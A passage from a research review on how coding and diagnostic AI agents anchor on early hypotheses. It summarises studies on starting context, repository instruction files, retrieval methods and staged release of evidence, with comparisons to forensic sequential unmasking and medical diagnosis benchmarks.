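In the requests case, the agent's chances of success fell while it was testing its theory, so getting agents to test their theories more may not be enough. A test helps only if the agent can tell from the result that the theory is wrong. The SymPy case is closer to the slow drift that *Capable but Unreliable* found in tool-using agents. Four runs are too few to show how common each pattern is, but applying the same method to a large sample with different starting reports could.

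Another, stricter definition of premature commitment is acting before having the necessary evidence. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) uses this definition, and a program lists the required evidence from the bug report before the agent starts. The definition does not depend on whether the agent's answer is right, so it can also catch lucky guesses. However, the list may omit necessary evidence because it is based on the report. If the report for ZooKeeper-2845 produced a list that covered only elections and synchronization, an agent could satisfy every item and still miss the shutdown function.

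Run length is a poor substitute for any of these measures. On DistDebug-Bench, Astra averaged 9 model calls per attempt and GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 32, yet Astra scored 13 points higher.

### Passing a diagnosis to a repair agent

A wrong diagnosis can do further harm if another agent starts from it. Jiang and colleagues examined this in a small test on six bugs. For each bug, GPT-5.4 had produced one diagnosis with full block coverage and one with none. A repair agent tried each bug three times with the full-coverage diagnosis, three times with the zero-coverage one and three times with no diagnosis, using the same model, tools and budget throughout.

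| Diagnosis supplied | Attempts that edited a correct file | Attempts that edited a marked block | Average model calls | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 40.9 | $2.02 |
| Poor | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 37.9 | $1.54 |
| Good | 11 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 31.6 | $1.34 |

The good diagnosis clearly helped, but it is less certain that the poor one did harm. If the poor diagnosis had no effect and each attempt still had an 11 per cent chance of editing a marked block, 18 independent attempts would all miss about 12 per cent of the time. Attempts on the same bug are not independent, so 18 misses are even more likely than that. The result is consistent with the larger study by Shi and colleagues, in which wrong locations usually lowered repair rates, but adds little to it.

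With a poor diagnosis, the repair agent spent about a quarter less than it did with none, and did no better. Agents may have searched less because they treated the diagnosis as correct. A team that tracked only spending could mistake this for an improvement. One of the researchers judged the edits by hand, and an edit to the right block does not necessarily fix the bug, so the pilot does not establish how many bugs the agents fixed.

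### Cloud failures and withheld evidence

Unlike these studies, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) systematically changed the evidence in the starting material. It tested six open models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Command R+ with 104 billion, on failures in two microservice applications. The failures came from artificial faults, 152 in one application and 148 in the other, so the right answers were known. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

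The prompt contained a set of alerts, which a program had extracted from three sources:

- **Metrics** are measurements such as memory use.
- **Logs** are messages that the services write as they run.
- **Traces** are records of requests passing from one service to another.

The model had to give three ranked hypotheses, each naming the fault's location, its type, and the path by which it had spread. In one version, the model received everything at once, including a map of the system. In two others, it explored the map with tools, either deciding each step as it went or making a plan first.

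Even the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, got both the location and the type right in one of its three hypotheses for at most 36 per cent of faults in the first application and 9 per cent in the second. The tools often did not improve accuracy on location or type, and the smaller models did much worse when they had to plan.

Riddell and colleagues then withheld one source of alerts at a time:

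| Evidence withheld | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Metrics | Accuracy on the location typically fell by 7 to 15 points |
| Logs | Accuracy on the type of fault fell by up to 13 points |
| Traces | Valid paths rose by up to 28 points, and accuracy on location and type together by up to about 7 |

The first two results are what one would expect from removing useful evidence. The third is more surprising, because the traces were genuine records of the failure. The researchers read the runs and found that models given traces concentrated on which service had called which and neglected other connections, such as which services shared a machine. The traces had apparently steered the models toward the connections they recorded.

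Another possible explanation is that the trace alerts were so numerous and noisy that they may have obscured more useful alerts. Riddell and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the experiment doesn't separate them. Replacing the traces with an equal volume of irrelevant alerts would help to do so, much as Xiao and Yu used a neutral history to measure the effect of length. The rise of 28 points means that the models invented fewer connections, but not necessarily that they understood the failure better, because a path counts as valid if all its links exist in the system, whether or not the fault spread that way.

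### How anchoring relates to wrong answers

To study the agents' reasoning, the team listed 16 failures found in a sample of runs. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 runs for these failures. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its judgements and found close agreement.

| Kind of failure | The failures |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; putting a cause after its effect; claiming a causal link without support; relying on weak evidence; anchoring; using invalid logic; contradicting itself |
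| Diagnosis of systems | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that merely reported the symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| Conduct of the investigation | Keeping a belief after contrary evidence; treating imagined tool results as real; speculating at length; repeating itself without progress; making arithmetic mistakes |

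GPT-5 labeled a run as anchored if the model went straight to a definite cause and considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives. This criterion is closer to premature commitment than to anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, because it doesn't depend on where the first idea came from. Anchoring and the other failures that persist throughout an investigation were more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models. Most runs contained several kinds of failure, and the average was between 4.6 and 5.1, depending on the workflow.

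The team compared the share of correct answers among runs with a given failure, p₁, with the share among runs without it, p₀:

risk difference = p₁ − p₀  relative risk = p₁ / p₀

Runs with anchoring were correct less often than runs without it. The risk difference was below −0.15 and the relative risk below 0.55, whether correctness was judged by location, type or both. For example, if 34 per cent of runs without anchoring were correct, fewer than 19 per cent of runs with anchoring would be. Three other failures had associations at least this strong: repeating without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after contrary evidence.

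This is better evidence against early commitment than the count of first files because it measures whether the model considered alternatives, not just where it ended up, but it is still a correlation. The instructions to GPT-5, the judge, refer to the correct answer as context and forbid marking a failure just because the model disagreed with it. GPT-5 may still be quicker to call a run anchored when it can see that the run went wrong. Llama 3.2 also had more of these failures and was the least accurate model overall, so part of the correlation may reflect general weakness.

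Such figures can easily mislead. For two of the other failures, blaming the reporting component and relying on weak evidence, runs that showed the failure were more likely to be correct than runs that did not. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring, which counts a run as correct if any of its three hypotheses is right and as flawed if any of them contains the failure. A model that was confident in its first answer still had to give two more, which were often weak.

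All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the smallest often failed to complete a plan. Their accuracy is a poor predictor of Astra's or Opus 5.5's, and a stronger model might use the traces that distracted these six. On DistDebug-Bench, the newer models still did much worse when the report named none of the faulty code. Nobody has yet withheld evidence from them on the same bugs, so we don't know how much of that difference comes from sticking to a first explanation.

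## Which files, logs and instructions should a debugging agent start with?

A debugging agent should start with a precise description of the failure and any files there is good reason to suspect. The case for including general background about the project is weaker. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that standing instruction files raised costs by about a fifth without reliably raising success. No single way of choosing files is clearly best, because each tends to miss a different kind of evidence.

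### What each method leaves out

| Way of choosing the material | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|
| A person picks it | Parts of the system that the person doesn't suspect |
| Keyword search | Files that share no words with the report |
| Embedding search, which compares meanings | Files that caused the failure but don't resemble its description |
| Program analysis, which follows links such as function calls | Causes that act through links it doesn't record |
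| A repository instruction file | Anything specific to this fault, because someone wrote the file beforehand |
| The agent explores for itself | Whatever its first searches don't lead to |

*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) compared several of these methods on 345 tasks from 25 software projects. In 101 of the tasks, the search tool received the output of a failing test and had to find the source files with the root cause. The table gives the average share of the right files that appeared in the first 20 results.

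| Search method | Failing tests, % | All 345 tasks, % |
|---|---|---|
| Program analysis (RepoMap) | 83.7 | 63.3 |
| Embeddings, Qwen3 8B | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| Keywords, with extra weight for file and symbol names | 69.6 | 49.4 |
| Embeddings, Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| Keywords, standard method (BM25) | 49.3 | 44.5 |
| Embeddings, Jina 0.5B | 26.1 | 48.2 |

Embedding search did relatively badly on failing tests because their output often names the test and not the code that broke, so the embedding models tended to rank test files above the faulty source file. Program analysis can follow the link from the test to the source, but it also misses some files. In an authentication failure in the web server Caddy, it missed the right file, which one embedding model ranked first. Merging the rankings from program analysis and the larger Qwen3 model raised the share on failing tests to 88.0 per cent.

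Program analysis may not keep its lead on other projects. A quarter of the 345 tasks come from one project, the web framework Gin. When Qin and Xie weighted each project equally, the overall figure for program analysis fell from 63.3 to 46.2 per cent, while the figure for the smaller Qwen3 model barely changed.

Search tools also return files when the repository contains no answer. Qin and Xie collected 50 issues whose cause was a dependency, an outside service or a user's mistake. They tried returning nothing when the best match scored poorly, but this rejected so many useful results that all three methods they tested did worse overall. An agent that starts from retrieved files may therefore assume that the fault is in the repository.

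Letting the agent search for itself doesn't solve the problem. On 287 of the tasks, three agents built on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reached none of the right files in 27 to 35 per cent of cases. The larger Qwen3 model found a right file that the GPT-5.4 agent had missed in 17 per cent of tasks, and the agent found one that the model had missed in 10 per cent.

Case studies in *ContextBench* (2026) show how a reasonable first search can lead an agent to miss part of a bug. In one case, the Django framework ignored a time-zone setting for several kinds of database. The agent searched for a function name that appears only in the MySQL code. It reproduced the bug with a SQLite database but fixed only the MySQL code, even though a directory listing had shown the SQLite and Oracle folders.

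In another case, an agent that searches a graph of the program found the right class and retrieved its functions for reading and writing items in a special dictionary, but not the function that creates the dictionary. Its patch created the dictionary incorrectly, and 26 tests failed.

### Measuring a starting context

Recall and precision measure how well a set of files or lines covers what the task requires:

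recall = necessary lines retrieved / all necessary lines

precision = necessary lines retrieved / all lines retrieved

Suppose the fix for the login fault depends on 40 lines about server clocks. An agent reads 100 lines, including 30 of those 40. Its recall is 30/40, or 0.75, and its precision is 30/100, or 0.30. If it reads 400 lines and covers all 40, recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 0.10. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.43 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

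These measures fit repair better than diagnosis. If 50 of the first 100 lines an agent reads are token refresh code, read to rule it out, those lines lower the agent's precision even though reading them was good practice. An agent that reads only code supporting its first theory could score very well if that theory is right.

### What agents read and what they keep

*ContextBench* applies these measures to 1,136 repair tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Experienced developers traced and marked the code that each accepted fix depended on. GPT-5 then tried to repair each bug five times using only the marked code. If any patch passed the tests, a second developer removed redundant code from the selection; otherwise, up to two more developers redid the marking. The final selections average about 460 lines across four files per task.

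The team recorded everything the agents read and required them to list the code they considered essential before submitting a patch. Recall and precision in the table refer to that list. The last column is the share of the necessary code that an agent had read but left off the list. All four models used Mini-SWE-Agent on a subset of 500 tasks.

| Model | Line recall, % | Line precision, % | Tasks solved, % | Necessary code read but not listed, % |
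|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 53.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 47.2 | 17.9 |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 40.2 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 52.9 | 36.4 | 43.1 |

The two models with higher recall solved more tasks, and ContextBench calls recall a meaningful predictor of success. Four models are too few to establish this, and a more capable model may be better at both searching and repairing. The link is less clear in a comparison of five harnesses that all used GPT-5, which removes differences between models. Mini-SWE-Agent had the highest line recall, at 60.6 per cent, but solved fewer tasks than three of the other four. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the program, solved the most tasks, 51.2 per cent, with the lowest line precision, 19.5 per cent. Reading a lot of unnecessary code evidently didn't prevent success, though differences of a few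 points on 500 tasks may be chance.

The last column suggests that finding evidence is only part of the difficulty. The team attributes some failed repairs to agents that found the necessary code but didn't use it. However, the lists are the agents' own accounts of what mattered, and a model could have used a function without listing it. The models are also from 2025, so the pattern may be weaker in current ones.

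### Do repository instruction files help?

More than 60,000 public repositories have a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The file typically describes the code and explains how to run the tests. Makers of coding agents recommend having one.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested these files on two sets of Python tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from well-known projects without such files. A new set has 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted each task once with no file and once with a file it had generated using the command its maker recommends. On the new set, it also attempted each task once with the developers' file. The table shows the share of the 138 tasks solved.

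| Agent | No file, % | Generated file, % | Developers' file, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3 30B | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

On average, generated files lowered success by about 2 points on the new set and 0.5 on SWE-bench Lite, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically reliable, but success was about 4 points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files increased the average cost by 20 per cent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 per cent on the new set, and the developers' files increased it by nearly as much.

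The files changed how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code. But they needed about as many steps as they did without the files, or more, to reach the first file that the real fix had changed, so the repository overviews didn't help them find the fault.

A likely reason is that the generated files repeat other documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the other documentation from the projects, generated files raised success by 2.7 per cent on average across the three agents they retested. An instruction file may therefore help more in a poorly documented project. They advise leaving out generated files for now and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that the agent couldn't find elsewhere.

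The wording of the task made a much larger difference. A language model had written detailed descriptions for the new tasks, with steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour. Rewriting SWE-bench tasks in the same way raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 57.0 to 70.8 per cent and Qwen3's from 30.3 to 46.9 per cent, without any instruction file. Some of the gain may come from hints, because the model that wrote the descriptions had seen the fix. However, it was instructed not to reveal the solution, and the researchers found no leaks in the descriptions for the new tasks.

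A later, much smaller study also found no clear effect on success. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran 17 tasks from three projects three times each per condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3 per cent of its runs without a context file and 55.6 per cent with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8 per cent without and 56.9 per cent with. The study is too small to rule out a useful effect. In Khatri's simulation, a study of this size would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57 per cent of the time.

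Khatri's examples suggest why such a file might not help. In the near misses he examined, agents failed because they got the repair wrong, not because they lacked a fact about the project. But in one project, the file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. Only a handful of tasks show this effect, and Khatri found it after the fact, but an agent can't easily infer this sort of instruction from the code.

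Khatri also describes a study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output. He suggests its results may differ from Gloaguen and colleagues' because one study used Codex agents and the other Claude agents, but this can't be quite right, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested both. The two studies also measured different things, and a file could save time in some projects without helping agents solve more tasks.

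### Search index or local files: nine Kubernetes bugs

An engineer writing for CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, tested three ways of giving an agent access to Kubernetes's millions of lines of code. He took nine bugs whose fixes were still under review and gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the issue descriptions. The agent could use a search index that combined keywords and embeddings, a local copy of the code, or both. Each session lasted at most five minutes.

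| Access to the code | Average time | Average model calls | Average tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index only | 1 min 16 s | 4 | 187,000 |
| Local copy only | 2 min 24 s | 6 | 189,000 |
| Both, index first | 2 min 25 s | 8 | 264,000 |

The index saved time, but it didn't ensure that the agent found every necessary change. In one bug, the agent with only the index corrected one sorting routine and missed a second. In another, all three versions of the agent fixed the central fault but missed changes needed elsewhere. Exploring the local copy could also mislead the agent. In a third bug, both versions that had the copy saw a partial fix already in the code and stopped too soon.

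The engineer graded each patch against the developers' proposed fix, but the article has no table of the scores and supports its conclusions about quality only with examples. The test also covered only nine bugs and one model, which is too little to rank the methods. Perhaps most usefully, all three methods did well on two bugs whose descriptions named the file, the function and the expected behaviour. Scores on DistDebug-Bench were likewise much higher when a report named a faulty method.

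### When background knowledge narrows the search

Vigraham (2026), in *When Context Hurts*, tested whether documents from an earlier team make agents consider more options or fewer. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents worked on each of ten software design problems (not bugs) under seven conditions, with 20 runs per condition. Another instance of the model counted how many of the known design choices each team had discussed. The table gives the average share of those choices discussed for the two most contrasting problems: a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a user can send, and a Kubernetes operator, which manages an application running on Kubernetes.

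| Material from an earlier team | Rate limiter, % | Kubernetes operator, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 47.5 |
| Approaches the team rejected | 70.0 | 43.1 |
| Transcript of its discussion | 59.2 | 25.6 |
| Finished code | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| An unrelated document instead | 39.2 | 46.9 |

Without documents, nearly all the teams building a rate limiter went straight to the same standard design. Any document, even an irrelevant one, made them consider more options. On the Kubernetes problem, the agents already considered many options, and the transcript and the code narrowed their discussion. Vigraham calls this reversal the crossover effect. Across the ten tasks, the less the teams explored without documents, the more the best document helped (a correlation of −0.82).

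That correlation depends heavily on the rate limiter task. The published figures for the other nine tasks give a correlation of only about −0.23. The rate limiter also accounts for six of the seven statistically significant gains. The evidence for narrowing comes from more tasks. There were 11 significant losses across seven tasks, and the transcript lowered the average on every task except the rate limiter.

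Vigraham also tried to reproduce the rate limiter's situation by telling agents which design to use. On a task scheduler, this reduced the share of choices they discussed from 27.5 to 10.5 per cent, but documents no longer widened the discussion. Adding background may likewise not undo the effect of a prompt that tells a debugging agent to look in the refresh code.

Vigraham doubts that the crossover applies to debugging, where context is more likely to contain facts the agent needs. The study also didn't measure the quality of the designs, so a wider discussion wasn't necessarily a better one. The results are best treated as a reason to run the same test on faults with several plausible causes.

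### Saving effort or keeping the search open

Qin and Xie ran a small experiment that comes closer to debugging. A GPT-5.5 agent had to find the relevant files for 45 tasks, 15 of which were failing tests. They varied only the files it started with. The agent could make up to 16 tool calls and submit up to three files.

| Starting files | Reached a right file, % of tasks | F1 of files submitted | Average tool calls |
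|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 0.32 | 3.7 |
| Random wrong files | 73 | 0.34 | 8.5 |
| Keyword search | 80 | 0.40 | 6.2 |
| Embedding search | 76 | 0.37 | 5.5 |
| Embeddings and program analysis combined | 80 | 0.40 | 5.4 |
| The right files | 100 | 0.63 | 4.2 |

Even starting with random wrong files helped the agent find a right one, probably because it searched more than twice as much as when it started with no files. An agent given no files may stop searching too early, so asking it to search for longer might help in a similar way. Starting with retrieved files worked slightly better than starting with random ones and took fewer calls. The combined search improved the result on 42 per cent of tasks and worsened it on 33 per cent, but much of that variation could be chance because each condition was run only once per task. The agent also didn't repair anything.

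Whether to supply files depends on how likely they are to contain the cause. If they do so with probability p, save s minutes when they do and waste d minutes when they don't, they save time on average when

p > d / (s + d)

For example, if files save 10 minutes when they are right and waste 20 when they are wrong, they must be right more than two thirds of the time to save time on average. If a misled agent is likely to report the wrong cause, d should also include the harm from that mistake.

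A small, selected starting context therefore makes more sense when the error output or a knowledgeable user points to particular code, or when the agent recovers well from a wrong start. GPT-5.6 Luna usually did recover when a fault localization tool gave it the wrong files. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) reports that material from earlier tasks helped only when it was compact and correctly selected. When agents could retrieve such material freely, it often helped little and sometimes made them do worse.

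Letting the agent explore freely is better when the report is vague, when the fault could lie outside the repository, or when the person choosing the files already has a theory. Removing trace alerts improved results in the cloud experiments, which suggests that even genuine evidence can distract an agent from better evidence. Whether a team should withhold evidence on purpose is a separate question. A team can also supply the likely files and require one search beyond them, such as a search for other places that use the same setting. In the Django case, such a search could have led the agent to the SQLite and Oracle code.

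## Does it help to withhold information or release it in stages?

Withholding a wrong guess helps some agents a good deal, but there is little evidence that releasing material in stages makes a diagnosis more accurate. Language models tested in 2025 did much worse when they received a task in pieces than when they received it all at once. The case for staging comes mainly from forensic science, where some laboratories have examiners record a judgement before they see information that could sway them.

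Withholding and staging are different designs, and it matters whether a team withholds an opinion or evidence:

| Design | In the login example | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold an opinion | The agent never learns that the user blames the refresh code | Whatever the user knows about the system |
| Withhold evidence for good | The agent never gets the request traces | Any clue that appears only in the traces |
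| Release everything in a planned order | The agent gets the symptoms, then the logs, then the user's opinion | Nothing in the end, but it starts with less to go on |

Wrong guesses hurt GPT-5.6 Luna more than any other model in Xiao and Yu's experiment, but withholding every guess would help even that model only if users were right less than about 59 per cent of the time. Withholding evidence is also risky, because a team facing a new fault can't know in advance which source will distract the agent. In the cloud experiments by Riddell and colleagues, removing the traces improved some results, while removing the metrics or logs made others worse.

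Releasing information in stages avoids losing it permanently, as withholding does. But a perfect reasoner would reach the same diagnosis whether it got the information in stages or all at once. If the logs and the user's opinion are independent given the cause, each multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, and the product is the same in either order. Staging can therefore improve a diagnosis only by making up for a weakness in the agent, such as searching less widely once it has a favourite hypothesis.

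### How forensic laboratories order evidence

A DNA sample from a crime scene may be degraded or contain material from several people, so the analyst has to decide which marks are real and how many people contributed. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may read an ambiguous mark as a match. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a fixed order of work:

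1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone and writes down which genetic features would include or exclude a person.
2. The analyst sees the profile of anyone who is expected to be in the sample, such as the victim, and updates the record.
3. The laboratory calculates how common the remaining possible profiles are in the population.
4. Only then does the analyst compare the suspects' profiles with the record.

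The proposal also calls for a case manager who knows the whole story, decides what to test, and never passes on facts that are irrelevant to interpreting the sample, such as a confession.

Under this scheme, analysts could change their first reading as often as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a biased change only makes it easier to see. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, limits changes. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. It could also have examiners state their confidence in each judgement before they see the suspect's material. They could then revise tentative judgements fairly freely, but changing a confident one would require a blind review by another examiner, or might be forbidden.

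A later extension covers other kinds of expert decision. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should begin with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned this into a worksheet for casework.

The evidence that context sways forensic examiners is fairly good. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A systematic review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed confirmation bias. Some of the early studies were weak,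 however. Brent Ostrum, commenting on the proposal by Krane and colleagues, noted that several of the studies it relied on used students, and that two studies of qualified fingerprint examiners had only five and six participants.

None of these experiments compares examiners who follow the staged procedure with examiners who don't. Jeffrey Wells similarly argued, in another comment on the 2008 proposal, that because nobody knew how often the bias occurred in DNA work, laboratories that adopted the procedure wouldn't know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues agreed that research was needed but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because it had wrongly identified a man named Mayfield. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to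 the mistake.

Critics also argue that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls this objection persistent and replies that irrelevant information can lower an examiner's threshold for declaring a match, which raises the risk of convicting an innocent person. This reply works because the examiner has a narrow question to answer. Whether two prints match doesn't depend on whether the suspect confessed, and the court can weigh the confession separately.

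A debugging agent usually has to interpret the evidence, as a forensic examiner does, and also decide what happened, as a court does. The user's suspicion helps with deciding which cause is most probable even if it is irrelevant to what a log line means, which is a reason to delay it rather than withhold it entirely. The suspicion can also be hard to separate from the symptoms. The report for ZooKeeper-2845 described the failure largely in terms of leader elections, so anyone who edited out the misleading parts would have had to guess where the fault lay.

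### The cost of receiving a task in pieces

The strongest evidence against staging comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which split each of 600 instructions from standard tests into small pieces. One instruction asks how long a boy will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours instead of five.

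GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task, ten times per instruction. In one control condition they got the original instruction, and in another they got all the pieces as a list in a single message. These are the results of five of the models on the programming task:

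| Model | Original instruction, % | All pieces in one message, % | One piece per message, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

Across all the models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39 per cent of their original level when the pieces came one at a time. They fell by only about 5 per cent when all the pieces came in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The drop was larger with one piece at a time even though a model could then submit several answers and needed only one to be right.

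Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi measured a model's best-case score on each instruction (the 90th percentile of its ten runs) and the gap between that and its worst case (the 10th percentile). The best case fell by 16 per cent on average, while the gap more than doubled, to around 50 points. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went. Similarly, small differences in a debugging agent's first commands can lead to different diagnoses.

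Early answers seem to be part of the problem. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 per cent when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 per cent when they waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so harder or vaguer problems may explain some of this difference. The measure may also favour late answers. A correct first answer ended the conversation, so it would always count as late if its timing was measured against the turns that actually took place.

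Better evidence that earlier answers do harm comes from a fix that Laban and Hayashi tried, a final message that repeated all the pieces. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent, still below the 90.9 per cent it scored when a single message with the same pieces opened the conversation. GPT-4o mini rose from 50.4 to 66.5 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for the single opening message. The final message held everything the models needed, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points probably comes from the earlier conversation, which included the models' own wrong answers. This resembles the contextual drag that Cheng and colleagues found with failed drafts. Even correct programs were 27 per cent longer when the pieces were split across messages, perhaps because the models patched their first attempts instead of starting again.

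Using fewer stages may not avoid the loss. When Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became unreliable with just two. The exception was translation, where each message added two sentences and the scores hardly changed. A model can translate new sentences without reconsidering the old ones, whereas in diagnosis a single log line can overturn all the agent's earlier conclusions.

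A planned protocol could still do better than these conversations. Nobody told the models that more information was coming, and the first message usually read like a request for a finished answer. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to a misunderstanding between user and model, not a lack of ability, and a method based on this idea reduced the loss significantly in a range of models. The fifteen models in the original experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39 per cent figure is a poor estimate for agents in late 2026.

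### Staged medical diagnosis

Doctors rarely get all the evidence at once. Two medical benchmarks reproduce this by giving a model a short description of a patient and requiring it to request the rest of the evidence.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step diagnostic encounters. The model begins with two or three sentences about the case. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. A third model grades the diagnosis, and the team adds up what the tests would have cost.

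The Microsoft team also built an orchestrator, a program that has one model play five roles. The first role keeps a list of the three most probable diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding. The second chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. The fourth monitors cost, and the fifth checks for errors.

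| Who made the diagnosis | Correct, % | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, on a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, no budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| o3 with several orchestrated panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

The comparison with physicians is less impressive than it looks because the 21 participants were generalists, worked on only the 56 most recent cases, and could not consult colleagues, books or search engines.

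The orchestrator raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across the models tested, though the single-panel gain for o3 was not statistically reliable. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrated version included toxins available in the hospital among its first ideas, asked about hand sanitizer, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues credit the ranked list and the role that argues against it, but they tested the roles only together, so each role's contribution is unknown.

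The experiment also doesn't show that staging improves diagnosis, because both o3 and its orchestrated version received the evidence in stages, and no version received the whole case at the start. Every patient was seriously ill, so the team couldn't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available" when a model asked for a test that was not in the case file. This revealed that the test was not on the path to the answer and discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry, so the team had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result consistent with the case. A debugging harness shouldn't invent log entries, but it could give the same reply for every file it withholds from the agent, whether or not the file matters.

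In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 newer models on 20 complex blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds: the first visit, the first week in hospital, and the planning of long-term treatment. The model requested information one item at a time and gave a diagnosis in every round. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1 per cent overall.

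Early mistakes often lasted. Of the 323 runs with a wrong or partly right diagnosis in the first round, 212 (65.6 per cent) still lacked a fully correct one in the third. Of the 307 that began with a fully correct diagnosis, 156 (50.8 per cent) no longer had one by the end. By Braitsch and colleagues' own counts, errors persisted about 1.3 times as often as correct diagnoses did (65.6 against 49.2 per cent), although they describe the rate as nearly twice as high.

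These figures also don't measure how often a model kept the same diagnosis. The standard rose each round, and by the third a model had to name the exact subtype of the cancer. In one case, models correctly identified a bone marrow disorder in the first round and later correctly changed the diagnosis to acute leukaemia, but most lost marks for leaving out part of the formal classification. The team checked 1,008 sets of reasoning for errors and found them in only 89, although anchoring was the most common cognitive bias in those 89.

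Some strong models were good at correcting their early mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong first diagnoses and Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, but Qwen3 Next corrected only one of 14. The samples for each model are small, but they suggest that not every language model holds on to its first diagnosis.

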